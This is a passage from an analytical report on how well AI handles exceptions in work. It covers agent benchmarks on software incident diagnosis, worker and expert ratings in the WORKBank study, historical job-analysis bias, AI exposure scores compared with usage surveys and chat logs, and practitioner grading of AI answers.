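| Stratus (with Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 63.7% | 17.9% | 83.3% | 59.0% |
| Codex | 57.8% | 15.4% | 66.7% | 41.0% |

All three agents were less than half as likely to both diagnose and repair a failure when it was new, which supports engineers who think machines cope worse with the unfamiliar. But Claude Code restored the service as often in new cases as in familiar ones, and its score fell because it diagnosed fewer of the new failures correctly. Agents often restored the service by matching a symptom to a standard remedy, much as Microsoft's engineers did when they rolled back a change.

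Thirteen problems is also a very small sample. When Clark and colleagues added background faults to the same problems, which ought to make them harder, Claude Code's success on new failures rose to 48.7 percent, close to its 52.0 percent on familiar ones. The new problems were probably also harder in themselves, since even an engineer with years of experience with disk errors may find them difficult to trace.

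### Results from companies that use agents

*Debugging the Debuggers* (2026) describes diagnosis agents in Microsoft's incident system that read alerts, maps of service dependencies and past incidents, then propose a remedy. When an agent fails, engineers often inspect what it did, change its instructions and rerun it by hand.

Lenovo has published fuller results from 53 days of live use, in which its system processed 10,492 incidents and correctly diagnosed 84 percent of them. A diagnosis counted as correct if the engineers' repair confirmed it. About 70 percent of the incidents were routine and local, mostly recurring types such as full disks, and the system diagnosed 97 percent of these correctly. The rest involved several components, ambiguous symptoms or incomplete evidence, and the system diagnosed 54 percent of them correctly, even with up to three further attempts.

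That is the closest any company has come to publishing separate results for repeated and new failures, though a hard incident isn't necessarily a new one. In older Microsoft research with similar findings, Wang and colleagues report that language models did better on incidents reported by machines than on those reported by customers, because the machine-reported ones were more repetitive.

### New to the team, or new to the model?

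When engineers call a failure new, they mean that their team hasn't seen it before. The same failure might appear in a language model's training data, which covers failures at many companies. Conversely, a failure the team has seen often can be missing from training data drawn from the public internet if it occurs in a program that only one company uses.

| Failure | New to the team? | New to a general model? |
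|---|---|---|
| A disk fills up again | no | no |
| A disk fills up for the first time | yes | no |
| An in-house program fails in its usual way | no | yes |
| An attacker finds an unknown flaw in an in-house program | yes | yes |

Even within one company, teams know different things. Pan and colleagues note that Microsoft's teams write guides without reading each other's, so they end up with near-duplicates. Some failures that were new to one team must have had a guide elsewhere in the company.

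The email service's first full disk was new to the diagnosis system that Chen and colleagues built, which had no earlier case to compare it with. GPT-4, the model inside that system, must have read about many full disks, but it labeled this one an "I/O Bottleneck". Its explanation correctly pointed to errors in reading and writing data but never mentioned a full disk. Clark and colleagues found something similar in 2026 when they planted disk errors. Such errors have been a research subject since at least 2007, yet every agent they examined attributed the problem to the application, and none ran a check on the disk. Having read about a kind of failure doesn't guarantee that a model will identify it when the evidence is indirect.

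Local knowledge makes a much larger difference. On incidents from the email service, GPT-4 scored 0.026 out of 1 at naming the cause from a summary of the incident alone, and 0.766 when it also saw a few similar past incidents with their causes. Some of that gap is only vocabulary, since no outsider would guess that the team calls one of its causes "DispatcherTaskCancelled". The higher score fell to 0.533 when rare causes counted as much as common ones.

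More recent agents show the same dependence. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) reports tests on incidents at an unnamed company. General coding agents ranked the correct cause first 24 percent of the time, and 74 percent of the time when they used a system that had first studied the company's data and stored what it learned.

Experienced engineers know things about their own systems that a general model doesn't, but this helps them less than it might seem to, because much of that knowledge is in the company's records, which a machine can read. In one example, the new system worked out on its first day how the company's monitoring data was organised. The Lenovo system also improved with use, and later diagnosed some types of failure that it had been unable to diagnose when they first appeared.

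The remaining failures are those that neither the records nor the published literature describe. Their share is below Chen and colleagues' 25 percent, since some causes that were new to the team will have been familiar elsewhere, but no study has counted them. The share also matters for forecasts, and a simple formula can estimate the chance that the next case is of a kind nobody has seen.

### Who handles the rest

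People are still better at careful repair. Fu and colleagues cite a 2026 test on databases in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4 percent of the problems, compared with 17.9 percent for the best automated system. Even without getting better at repair, agents may reduce the number of engineers a company needs by doing most of the diagnosis.

Lenovo had about 198 incidents a day, and resolving one used to take three experienced engineers about two and a half hours. If every incident had taken that long, the work would have occupied roughly 185 people on eight-hour days. If only the 16 percent that the system misdiagnosed still took that much work, roughly 30 people would be enough.

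The true saving must be smaller. A full disk can hardly have taken seven and a half hours of work, the incidents the system gets wrong are probably the slow ones, and engineers still have to make the repairs. But the 30 would need to be able to diagnose the hard cases, and they would spend nearly all their time on those cases.

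## Workers and AI experts rate the same tasks

In the four jobs so far, outsiders and practitioners mostly described the work in different terms. Forecasters read task lists, while pilots and machine operators talked about their shifts. Shao, Zope and colleagues at Stanford made a more direct comparison in *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025). They asked workers and AI experts to rate the same tasks on the same scale, and compiled the results in a database called WORKBank.

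They started from O*NET's task statements. A language model picked out the occupations that mainly involve computers and the tasks that someone could finish on one, and the researchers dropped tasks that people did about once a month or less. Between January and May 2025 they recruited workers online and kept the 104 occupations with at least ten respondents, which left 1,500 workers and 844 tasks. The workers talked about their jobs in a short recorded interview, then rated tasks from their own occupation, skipping any they had never done.

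Fifty-two AI experts rated the same tasks, with at least two experts for each. About half of them were doctoral students, and the rest were academics and people from companies such as Google and Amazon. Both groups used a five-level scale of human involvement:

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| H1 | The AI agent does the task alone |
| H2 | The agent needs a little human input to perform at its best |
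| H3 | Agent and human are equal partners and do better together than either would alone |
| H4 | The agent needs human input to complete the task |
| H5 | The agent cannot function without continuous human involvement |

### What the 47.5 percent means

Shao and colleagues took each group's majority answer for each task. These answers matched on only 26.9 percent of the tasks. Workers chose a higher level than the experts on 47.5 percent. They were two levels higher on 16.4 percent, according to the project's website, Stanford SALT Lab's *Future of Work with AI Agents*. On the remaining quarter or so, about 216 tasks, the experts thought people were needed more than the workers did.

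Agreement of 26.9 percent is poor, since two people choosing at random among five levels would match 20 percent of the time. Workers chose the higher level in about two-thirds of the mismatches.

Shao and colleagues interpret the mismatch as a difference between how much involvement workers want and how much the technology requires. If they are right, the mismatch is weak evidence about whether the work is routine. For example, a graphic designer who loves sketching could choose H4 while believing that software would sketch perfectly well.

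The survey asked workers how much collaboration with an AI system "would be needed to complete this task effectively", so their answers are partly judgements of need. But earlier questions had asked how much they enjoyed the task and how worried they would be about losing their job. One reason they could tick for why collaboration was needed was that the task involved high-stakes decisions "which I would like to control". A worker's H4 could reflect knowledge of the task, a wish to keep it, or ignorance of what AI can do, and we can't distinguish these from the rating alone.

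Shao and colleagues also asked workers how much they wanted AI to do each task for them. Workers were less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed, or whose automation might put them out of a job. After accounting for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, only about 5 percent of the remaining variation in their answers came from differences between tasks, and nearly all the rest came from workers giving different answers about the same task. If the involvement ratings vary as much, the majority answer from the seven or so workers who rated each task could easily be a level too high or too low.

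The experts did not agree closely with one another either. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, was 0.51 for their involvement ratings, even though Shao and colleagues had arranged extra reviews to keep ratings of the same task from being far apart. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. Many of the one-level differences between workers and experts may therefore be noise, so the 16.4 percent is better evidence of real disagreement than the 47.5 percent.

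The scale also doesn't specify whether the human involved has to be the worker who does the task now. Waymo's taxis still need people, but not in the driver's seat, so an expert could reasonably rate driving H2.

### Where they disagreed

These are eight of the ten occupations in which the two groups' ratings differed most:

| Occupation | Workers' most common level | Experts' most common level |
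|---|---|---|
| Financial examiners | H4 | H1 |
| Power distributors and dispatchers | H4 | H3 |
| Lawyers | H3 | H2 |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | H2 | H1 |
| Travel agents | H2 | H1 |
| Public relations specialists | H3 | H4 |
| Transportation planners | H3 | H4 |
| Aerospace engineers | H3 | H5 |

The gap is widest for financial examiners, who check that banks and other firms follow the law. Bookkeepers and travel agents also disagreed with the experts, but they most often answered that an AI agent would need only a little help.

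In the last three rows, the experts saw more need for people than the workers did. The experts also rated most mathematicians' tasks H5, and two of the mathematicians interviewed agreed, one of them calling AI "useless at this moment". That was in early 2025. By autumn 2026, AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Workers and AI experts can both be wrong in the same direction, and a rating can go out of date just as quickly when they agree on it.

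### Reasons, uncertainty and expertise

In the interviews, 28 percent of workers expressed fears or negative feelings about using AI. Of these, 45 percent doubted that it was accurate, capable or reliable, 23 percent feared losing their job, and 16 percent thought it lacked human qualities. Doubts about whether AI works were about twice as common as fears about jobs, which is some reason to treat the workers' ratings as judgements and not just attempts to protect their jobs. But workers can distrust AI for reasons other than knowing the exceptions in their work.

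Workers also rated how much each task involved "uncertainty" or high-stakes decisions, and how much it required specialised knowledge, including "unspoken wisdom". On both the workers' and the experts' ratings, H5 tasks stood out for interpersonal communication, and on the experts' ratings they also stood out for specialised knowledge. They did not stand out for uncertainty, though they should have if exceptions are what make people indispensable.

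This result is weak evidence against the practitioners' case. The question combined uncertainty with high stakes, although a task can easily have one without the other. The researchers had also excluded tasks that people do rarely, which would have left out some kinds of trouble. Workers could tick "dynamic" tasks, which require adapting to changing circumstances, as a reason for needing collaboration. That answer would be a better measure, but the paper gives no totals for it.

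Practitioners also called plenty of their own work repetitive. Workers were positive about automating 46 percent of the tasks, and where they were at least moderately keen, they ticked "repetitive or tedious" as a reason 47 percent of the time. Some of the tasks they wanted to hand over were exceptions, which arise only when something has gone wrong. Payroll clerks gave one of the highest scores in the study, 4.6 out of 5, to having AI issue and record pay adjustments after earlier errors. Airline ticket agents and travel clerks gave one of the lowest, 1.5, to having it trace lost baggage, which is also an exception. Only a handful of people rated each task, but the difference is plausible. Correcting a payslip is mostly a matter of applying rules, whereas tracing a lost bag usually involves dealing with an upset passenger.

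In a more recent survey, *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 202 workers about 171 O*NET tasks that they knew well. They compared the answers with each task's exposure to AI, measured by an index based on AI patents. Workers associated the more exposed tasks with novelty, creativity, happiness and freedom, and the less exposed ones with dealing with people in person. Novelty here means making something new, not coping with faults, so the survey provides little evidence about exceptions. It does suggest that a worker can be right to find a task interesting but wrong to conclude that AI won't affect it.

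### How experts fill the gaps in a description

Ranjit and colleagues mention that people can interpret O*NET's ambiguous task descriptions differently. The OECD's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* shows how experts respond when a description leaves something out. In July 2022, the OECD gave 12 computer scientists 13 tasks from German and American tests that certify workers in six occupations, including cosmetology, nursing and metalwork. The experts rated their confidence, from 0 to 100 percent, that AI or a robot could do each task.

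The experts' average confidence ranged from 10 to 92 percent, depending on the task. Most tasks with short descriptions got higher ratings than those with long ones. The OECD suggests that a short description may convey "false simplicity" because it omits key points. One task was to make a 3D computer model, but the description didn't specify the object, which could have been a cup or a car. The instructions for a perm were detailed but didn't mention hair types, which affect how long the product has to stay on. Some experts searched the internet to find out what the work involved.

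The descriptions were clear enough for all the experts to rate, and a majority agreed on 9 of the 13 tasks. But the experts had to supply their own assumptions, which is probably one reason the most optimistic averaged 73 percent across the tasks and the most pessimistic 30 percent.

It is also uncertain how much the short descriptions misled the experts. They had 19 percent confidence in automating the perm, which had a long description, and 35 percent in automating a manicure, which had a short one. But the OECD points out that a manicure may be easier for a robot than working with chemicals on someone's head. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to show different experts long and short descriptions of the same task.

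In September, the OECD tried again with videos and fuller analyses of the tasks. It also changed what the experts had to rate, so the two rounds aren't comparable. The experts found the new rating scales confusing, and the OECD decided to look for other uses for the tasks.

The OECD experts' opinions of AI predate ChatGPT and are obsolete, but the problem with task descriptions remains. The WORKBank experts worked from O*NET's task statements, which probably gave them less information than the OECD experts had for most of their tasks. Some OECD experts proposed pairing an AI specialist with someone who knows the occupation. WORKBank collected both views but kept them separate, so a financial examiner who chose H4 never had to explain why to an expert who chose H1.

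### Nursery teachers and dog pound attendants

The clearest evidence that outsiders can underrate a job comes from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, O*NET's predecessor. In its third edition, from 1965, government analysts scored the complexity of each occupation's dealings with data, people and things. The lowest score meant "no significant relationship".

*Work, Jobs, and Occupations* (Miller, Treiman and colleagues, 1980) is a review of the Dictionary done at the government's request. Cain's chapter, *An Assessment of the Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, describes some of the scores. Analysts rated nursery school teachers and practical nurses as having little or no significant relationship to data, people or things, and rated the work of dog pound attendants as more complex. They scored typists, who were mostly women, as having no significant relationship to things, but scored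 the mostly male workers who tended typesetting machines as having one.

In 1975, Witt and Naherny accused the Dictionary of undervaluing women's jobs. The government dropped the "no significant relationship" category from the fourth edition, published in 1977. Typing's rating for work with things changed from 8 to 2, on a scale where lower numbers mean more complex work.

Cain tested the change by comparing the scores the two editions gave to the same jobs in a 1971 survey of 60,441 people in the labour force. Apart from changes caused by dropping the category, more than 90 percent of the scores stayed the same. The main effect was higher scores for women's clerical jobs. Cain concluded that the fourth edition did not appear to undervalue women's work overall, but noted that nobody had an independent measure of complexity to check the scores against.

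That conclusion is about averages, and child care was still rated low. The Dictionary's later entry for child-care workers, *Nursery School Attendant*, lists teaching children songs, drawing and handwork, and maintaining discipline. Yet the occupation's code, 359.677-018, puts its dealings with people at level 7, "serving", one step from the bottom of a scale on which instructing is level 2 and supervising is level 3.

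These scores measure complexity, not how routine a job is, but the analysts seem to have had trouble separating the two. The Dictionary also recorded whether a job involved repetitive or continuous processes. Cain ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many ratings. The rating for repetitive work had a correlation of −0.81 with the main dimension, complexity.

Some jobs may have been rated repetitive partly because an analyst already thought of them as simple, though complex jobs may also really be less repetitive. For the fourth edition, a single analyst gave a job all its ratings at one sitting, and Cain suspected a halo effect, in which one judgement influences the next. For the third edition, different analysts had rated different sets of traits, and the ratings were less closely related. Autor and colleagues took their proxies for routine work from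 the fourth edition, but used other scales.

The analysts also had little evidence about many of the jobs. In a sample of the fourth edition's titles, 16 percent had no on-site analysis behind them and another 29 percent had only one. Of the workplaces for which Cain had records, 67 percent were in manufacturing, which employed about a third of workers. Retail and services employed two-fifths of workers but provided only 11 percent of the workplaces. The analysts probably studied factory jobs most closely and jobs like child care among the least closely.

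### Why workers might talk up their jobs

O*NET now gets many of its ratings from people in the job. They have reason to make their jobs look demanding, because employers use job analysis, the systematic study of what a job involves, to decide whom to hire and how much to pay.

Morgeson and Campion (1997), in *Social and Cognitive Sources of Potential Inaccuracy in Job Analysis*, listed 16 ways such ratings might go wrong. Some are social, including the wish to make a good impression. Others are cognitive, such as limited or biased processing of information, and would also affect outsiders.

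*Self-Presentation Processes in Job Analysis* (Morgeson, Delaney-Klinger and colleagues, 2004) reports the first direct test of whether workers' wish to look good distorts the results of job analysis. The field experiment compared workers' responses to statements about tasks, abilities and broader competencies. Workers exaggerated their abilities more than their tasks, mainly by claiming abilities that the job did not require. This makes sense, since a supervisor can easily check whether someone files court papers but not whether the filing takes good judgement.

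The result suggests that practitioners are more reliable about whether exceptions happen than about whether handling them needs the people who do the job now. A facilities manager's report that six timesheets were missing is about tasks and is probably accurate. The manager's further claim that only an experienced person could have tracked them down is about ability, so it is more likely to be inflated. Answers to Shao and colleagues' question about specialised knowledge and unspoken wisdom are the kind most likely to be inflated.

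Automation could make workers more tempted to inflate their ratings, but Morgeson and colleagues did not ask about it. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may not have answered honestly because they feared for their jobs. But workers welcomed automation for nearly half of their tasks, so they can't have inflated every rating.

### Everyone's job but mine

In surveys, people regularly expect AI to affect other workers more than themselves. In December 2022, the Pew Research Center asked employed Americans what impact AI would have over the next twenty years. Of the 5,145 workers Ford (2026) analysed in *Substance or Spectacle*, 71 percent expected a major impact on workers generally, but only 40 percent expected one on themselves.

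Ford argues that the gap alone cannot show that workers are fooling themselves, because nobody knows each worker's true exposure. If AI were going to transform four jobs in ten and leave the rest unchanged, and everybody knew which ones, every worker would correctly say that AI will have a major impact on workers generally, but only 40 percent would say so about themselves. The gap would be 60 points, twice as large as Pew's, without any bias.

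Some of the differences between workers in Pew's data look sensible. Workers aged 65 and over were about 20 percentage points less likely than those under 30 to expect a major impact on themselves, presumably because many will have retired before it arrives.

A survey could reveal bias by having workers give numerical estimates of both their own chance of being replaced and the average worker's chance. Across a representative sample, the two estimates should have the same average, just as people's own incomes average out to the average income. If the average for their own chances were clearly lower, some workers would have to be wrong about themselves or about everyone else.

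Ford used Pew's data to ask whether the gap depends on experience with AI. If using AI makes its effects more concrete, heavy users should have a smaller gap than light users. If people reassure themselves with what they learn about AI's failings, heavy users should have a larger gap. If people have a fixed habit of thinking themselves safer than others, the gap should be the same for both groups.

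Ford counted workers as heavy users if they reported using AI several times a day or almost constantly, and reweighted the light users to match the heavy users in age, income, industry and other characteristics. The table shows the estimated share of each group that expected a major impact on themselves.

| Expected impact on workers generally | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| Minor or none | 8.6% | 8.8% |
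| Major | 48.7% | 59.1% |

Among light users, those who expected a major impact on workers generally were 40 points more likely than the others to expect one on themselves, compared with 50 points among heavy users. Heavy users' expectations for themselves were therefore more closely tied to their expectations for workers generally, and Ford concludes that experience makes the risk feel real. On this view, the workers who think AI won't affect them are mostly those who haven't used it much.

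The data don't establish that. Heavy users may simply have jobs that AI will change more, and Ford could adjust only for broad industries, not for people's particular jobs. Ford replies that if heavy users' jobs were more exposed, personal concern should also have been higher among those who expected little impact on workers generally, and it was not. But hardly anyone in that group would expect a major impact on themselves, whatever their job, so a difference would be hard to detect. People who already thought AI mattered to their work may also have started using it more.

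The timing is also a problem, because Pew ran the survey only about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, yet 35 percent of the workers counted as heavy AI users. Most of them must have been thinking of tools like voice assistants and recommendations, which would have taught them little about whether AI could do their job. The result may mean only that people who notice AI around them also expect it to affect them.

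Expert forecasts seem to change workers' minds very little. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment that the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran on 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Some participants read that experts expected AI to be able to replace people in many professions by 2026, others read 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no date. All then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's.

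The forecasts barely changed those estimates. Only the 2060 date significantly increased worry about losing a job, perhaps because participants found it more believable than the earlier dates. These beliefs may be "stubborn", as Menon and Zhang call them, but a person who knows the work and doubts a stranger's forecast would have answered the same way. The only way to distinguish stubbornness from informed doubt is to check workers' claims against what happens.

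## Office work: exposure scores against workers' reports and grades

There are two ways to check exposure scores for office work. Surveys now record which tasks workers use AI for, and researchers have paid workers to grade AI's attempts at tasks from their own occupations. Like the scores, both start from O*NET's lists of work activities.

### How a receptionist gets a score

Eloundou and colleagues first released their exposure scores in 2023 and published them in 2024. Raters take an O*NET task and judge whether a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering the quality. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, explain the four possible labels:

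| Label | Could AI halve the time at equal quality? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | No | 0 |
| E1 | Yes, a general-purpose system alone could | 1 |
| E2 | Only with additional software or links to the organisation's systems | ½ |
| E3 | Only if the system can also interpret images | ½ |

Human raters and GPT-4 both applied the rubric. GPT-4 had no evidence about the workplace and was not asked to explain its reasoning. Researchers were still using GPT-4's 2023 labels in employment studies in 2026.

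The example below shows how labels become a score for a receptionist with six tasks. The labels and weights are made up. Eloundou and colleagues give O*NET's core tasks a weight of 1 and its supplemental tasks a weight of ½.

| Task | Label | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greet visitors and direct them | E0 | 0 | 1 |
| Answer calls and take messages | E2 | ½ | 1 |
| Schedule appointments | E2 | ½ | 1 |
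| File and maintain records | E2 | ½ | 1 |
| Proofread documents | E1 | 1 | ½ |
| Sort the mail | E0 | 0 | ½ |

The weighted scores add up to 2 and the weights to 5, so the occupation scores 0.4. Most of that comes from the three E2 tasks, which each get half a point by convention. The receptionist would score 0.1 if E2 tasks got no points and 0.7 if they got a full point each. Eloundou and colleagues published all three versions, as α (no points), β (half a point) and ζ (a full point).

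Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle how much credit a task should get for software that nobody has built yet. They had seven newer models relabel every O*NET task and combined the results into an index. The index shows fewer exposed workers than the 2023 labels if tasks that need such software get the usual half point, but more if only E1 tasks are included.

The rubric also allows for more exceptions than people on either side tend to assume. A task can score high even if a person still handles every exception. Suppose the receptionist spends an hour a day on scheduling, with 40 minutes for ordinary bookings and 20 for exceptions, such as double bookings and callers who insist on being seen today. If AI made all the ordinary bookings instantly and did nothing else, the task would take 20 minutes, less than half the original time, and would earn full credit. But if the exceptions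 took 35 minutes of the hour, AI could not halve the time by making the ordinary bookings. The task should then score 0, and a rater who pictured only the ordinary bookings would score it too high.

Mouchel and colleagues ran each of the models they used as raters with and without extra context, which consisted of news and research passages, six facts about the occupation, and an instruction to split the task into parts and base the label on whichever part took the most time. The context changed the level of the scores more than it improved the ranking of the tasks. This doesn't show that the models already allowed for exceptions, because the six facts covered matters such as face-to-face discussion and the importance of being exact, and none was about how often things go wrong.

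### Where workers use AI

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether exposure scores predict what workers do. It uses four waves of a national survey, from August 2025 to May 2026, covering about 14,000 American workers in all. Each worker saw the ten most important activities for their occupation, ticked the ones they did, and then ticked the ones they regularly used generative AI for. By May 2026, 45 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs.

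Bick and colleagues compared AI use with six exposure scores. Five explained between 5 and 53 percent of the variation in use across occupations. The sixth, from 2018, before chatbots became common, explained less than 1 percent. Eloundou's α, which doesn't count additional software, explained about 5 percent, and ζ, which counts it fully, explained about 50 percent. The outsiders who assumed that companies would build this software seem to have been right.

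The scores did worse at predicting what a particular worker would do. Occupation alone explained about 18 percent of the variation in whether an individual used AI at work, and the best exposure scores explained about half as much. The scores sort occupations reasonably well on average, but some of their errors are large. The table compares the share of an occupation's workers using AI with the share Bick and colleagues predicted from its ζ score.

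| Occupation | Actual use | Predicted use |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 7.6% | 54.0% |
| Medical secretaries | 16.8% | 61.0% |
| Bank tellers | 18.1% | 51.8% |
| Data entry keyers | 26.7% | 56.1% |
| Customer service representatives | 30.1% | 61.0% |
| Chief executives | 79.7% | 52.4% |
| Special education teachers | 70.9% | 38.6% |
| Construction equipment operators | 60.7% | 19.5% |

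The occupations that use AI less than predicted are mainly clerical. The figures at the bottom look stranger, and some are probably due to chance. Bick and colleagues included occupations with as few as 20 respondents, and in a sample that small, a figure of 60 percent could easily be off by 20 points.

### Missed variety or other obstacles?

Practitioners might attribute low AI use in clerical work to variety that outsiders overlooked. Bick and colleagues suggest other explanations, including confidential data, compliance rules, standardised workflows, modest computer skills and little incentive to try AI, but they did not test these one by one. In their model, a worker uses AI for a task when the gain exceeds the cost of adopting it. Adoption would therefore fall whether unexpected variety reduced the gain or data rules or weak skills raised the cost.

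The results for individual tasks give a little evidence on whether exceptions are the main thing keeping AI out of offices. Workers used AI much less than predicted to check documents for accuracy or compliance (7.9 percent against a predicted 27.6) and to notify others of emergencies or problems (6.9 against 21.2). They used it much more than predicted to resolve personnel or operational problems (40.3 against 16.8) and to investigate them (49.7 against 26.6). Managers do a lot of this problem-solving, and they are freer than clerks to choose their tools. Asking AI for advice on a problem is also very different from handing the problem over. Still, if exceptions were the main obstacle, workers should have used AI less than predicted for problem-solving, and they used it more.

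People who do the same task also differ widely in whether they use AI for it. The task explains about 11 percent of this variation. The task and the individual worker together explain 44 percent, while age, sex, race and education add almost nothing. Some of the difference between workers could come from how varied their work is, because one receptionist's day may be much more eventful than another's. But experience with AI seems to matter too. Among AI users in the same occupation who did the same number of tasks, those who had already been using it six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks on average.

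Keen people may have started using AI earlier, so Bick and colleagues also looked for differences that enthusiasm couldn't explain. For each task a worker did, they predicted the worker's AI use on their other tasks from how common AI use was among other people who did those tasks. A rise of 10 percentage points in AI use on a worker's other tasks went with a rise of 5 to 7 points on the task in question. The method assumes that, within a broad group of occupations, keen users don't have different sets of tasks from everyone else. If that is right, part of the clerical gap comes from learning and would shrink with time, however eventful the work is.

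Clerks may also report little AI use even when AI has taken over some of their work. If a clinic puts an AI system on its phone line, the calls it answers never reach the receptionist, who can truthfully report not using AI.

### What chat logs record

Instead of asking workers, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have used software to sort samples of their companies' user chats into O*NET's categories. Bick and colleagues compared the results with their survey by calculating each of 332 activities' share of all AI use in each source. The table shows the correlations between sources, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

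| | Survey | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.11 | | |
| Anthropic | 0.34 | 0.38 | |
| Microsoft | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

All six correlations are below 0.4. When Bick and colleagues grouped the activities into nine broad categories, the correlation between OpenAI's and Anthropic's data rose to 0.94, and the survey's correlation with each of them rose to nearly 0.6. Microsoft's data still did not match any of the others.

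Much of the disagreement seems to come from how the software sorts the chats. O*NET usually describes a task by its purpose, while a chat shows only the activity. If an economics professor asks a chatbot to analyse some data, O*NET would count this as researching a topic in the professor's field. The software has no information about the user's occupation, so it may assign the chat to a data-analysis task that belongs to other occupations. More than 15 percent of OpenAI's chats ended up under "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations that list that activity.

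Chatbot users are also a skewed sample of the workforce. Yin and Ogut (2026) report in *Who Uses AI?* that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32 percent of consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude but 3.4 percent of American jobs. Food preparation accounts for 0.7 percent of conversations and 8.8 percent of jobs. Yin and Ogut used chat data to estimate how AI exposure had affected employment since ChatGPT's release. When they replaced the consumer conversations with Anthropic's business traffic and changed nothing else, the estimated effect changed sign.

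Chat data also depend partly on outsiders' ratings. Mouchel and colleagues point out that Anthropic's measure of AI use by task gives zero to any task with a 2023 score of E0, however often people use Claude for it.

Chat logs may be less informative about office work than incident logs were for pilots and software engineers, even though people make them as they work. A request to make an email firmer could concern an ordinary payment reminder or the fourth letter to a supplier that has broken its contract, and the sorting software would file both under editing.

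### Counting hours instead of tasks

The clerical gap may also come from the way the scores add tasks together. O*NET's core tasks are those that most workers do and consider important, which aren't necessarily the tasks that take up most of the day. *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) weighted tasks by working time instead.

O*NET's surveys record how often workers do each task but not how long it takes. To estimate durations, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had a language model compare pairs of tasks from the same occupation and pick the one that takes longer. They then solved for durations that fit these comparisons and, given how often people do each task, add up to a normal working day.

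Weighting tasks by time can change a score substantially. By Eloundou's method, 44 percent of a massage therapist's tasks are exposed to AI, including writing treatment plans and keeping records, but those tasks take up an estimated 16 percent of the therapist's time. If proofreading takes 2 percent of the day for the receptionist above, its weight falls from a tenth to a fiftieth.

Weighting tasks by time lowered the exposure of most occupations and raised it for those that were already the most exposed. Eleven of the 25 most exposed occupations changed, and the list shifted from clerical towards analytical work. This shift is consistent with Bick and colleagues' survey, so some of the overprediction for clerical workers may come from counting tasks instead of hours.

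But the method can't measure how much time exceptions take. The listed tasks have to fill the whole day, so it counts an hour spent chasing a missing document as part of one of them. The language model probably also compares the tasks as if both went smoothly, much as a human outsider would.

### Tasks that have moved to AI

Using AI for a task is different from handing the task over to it. In July 2026, Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed American adults about ten common office tasks. Twenty percent said AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor, according to Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026).

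The results for record-keeping may help explain why clerks report so little AI use. Only 25 percent of people who keep records use AI for it, the lowest rate of the ten tasks, compared with 57 percent for designing software and computer systems. Yet record-keeping ranked third among the tasks that had moved from other people to AI, and 5.3 percent of all respondents reported such a move. If a manager gives records to AI instead of a clerk, the manager becomes the AI user and the clerk has less to do. A survey that asks clerks whether they use AI would miss this. Epoch AI cautions that losing a task doesn't necessarily mean losing a job.

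Workers still rarely hand a task over to AI completely. AI did most or all of the work for 10 percent of people who design software and for less than 7 percent of people doing any other task. Workers used 66 percent of AI's output unchanged or with minor edits, and substantially reworked or redid 5 percent. They saved time on 37 percent of tasks when AI did part of the work and on 53 percent when it did most of it, but about one AI-assisted task in six took longer than before.

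If AI usually does part of a task, the part left to the worker might be the exceptions. Epoch AI didn't ask which part was left, so it could equally be the final check or the part that involves talking to someone.

### Workers grade AI's answers

A more direct test is to let AI attempt the work and have practitioners grade it. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) did this at MIT FutureTech in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. GPT-4 first picked out the O*NET tasks, 63 percent of the total, on which a language model might cut the time needed by at least 10 percent. GPT-5 then wrote a realistic example of each task in about 150 words, and 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered the examples in at most 700 words each.

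The graders had at least six months' experience in the occupation. They first confirmed that the example was realistic and representative of the task, then graded five models' answers from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see them. A 7 meant the answer was just good enough to use without edits, an 8 meant it matched an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better. Nobody told the graders that AI had written the answers, which is an advantage over surveys such as WORKBank, where workers' opinions of AI could affect their ratings.

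By July 2026 there were 60,845 grades covering 6,648 tasks. Across all the models, including old and small ones, 60 percent of answers got at least a 7, 50 percent at least an 8, and 27 percent a 9. Mertens and colleagues fitted curves to show how these rates changed with the time a person would need for the task. For the lowest passing grade, the curve is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(1.02 − 0.27 · log₁₀ T)))

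where T is the time in minutes. The curves imply these success rates:

| Time a person would need | Good enough to use | As good as an average worker | Better than an average worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 68% | 58% | 33% |
| 100 minutes | 62% | 51% | 28% |
| 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours) | 55% | 45% | 24% |

Newer models did better on tasks of every length. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models of spring 2024 gave usable answers around 60 percent of the time, and the best models of the third quarter of 2025 did so more than 70 percent of the time. At that pace, the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. Mertens and colleagues also calculate that the length of task models can handle at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. They prefer to measure progress by the failure rate, because success varies so little with task length that a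 tiny improvement in success corresponds to a huge increase in length.

Office and administrative support tasks had a success rate of 63.9 percent, a little above average. Legal tasks had the lowest rate, at 49.8 percent, and installation, maintenance and repair tasks the highest, at 69.0 percent. The test covered only the parts of repair work that someone can do in writing, so these rates don't show that AI is better at repairing boilers than at drafting contracts.

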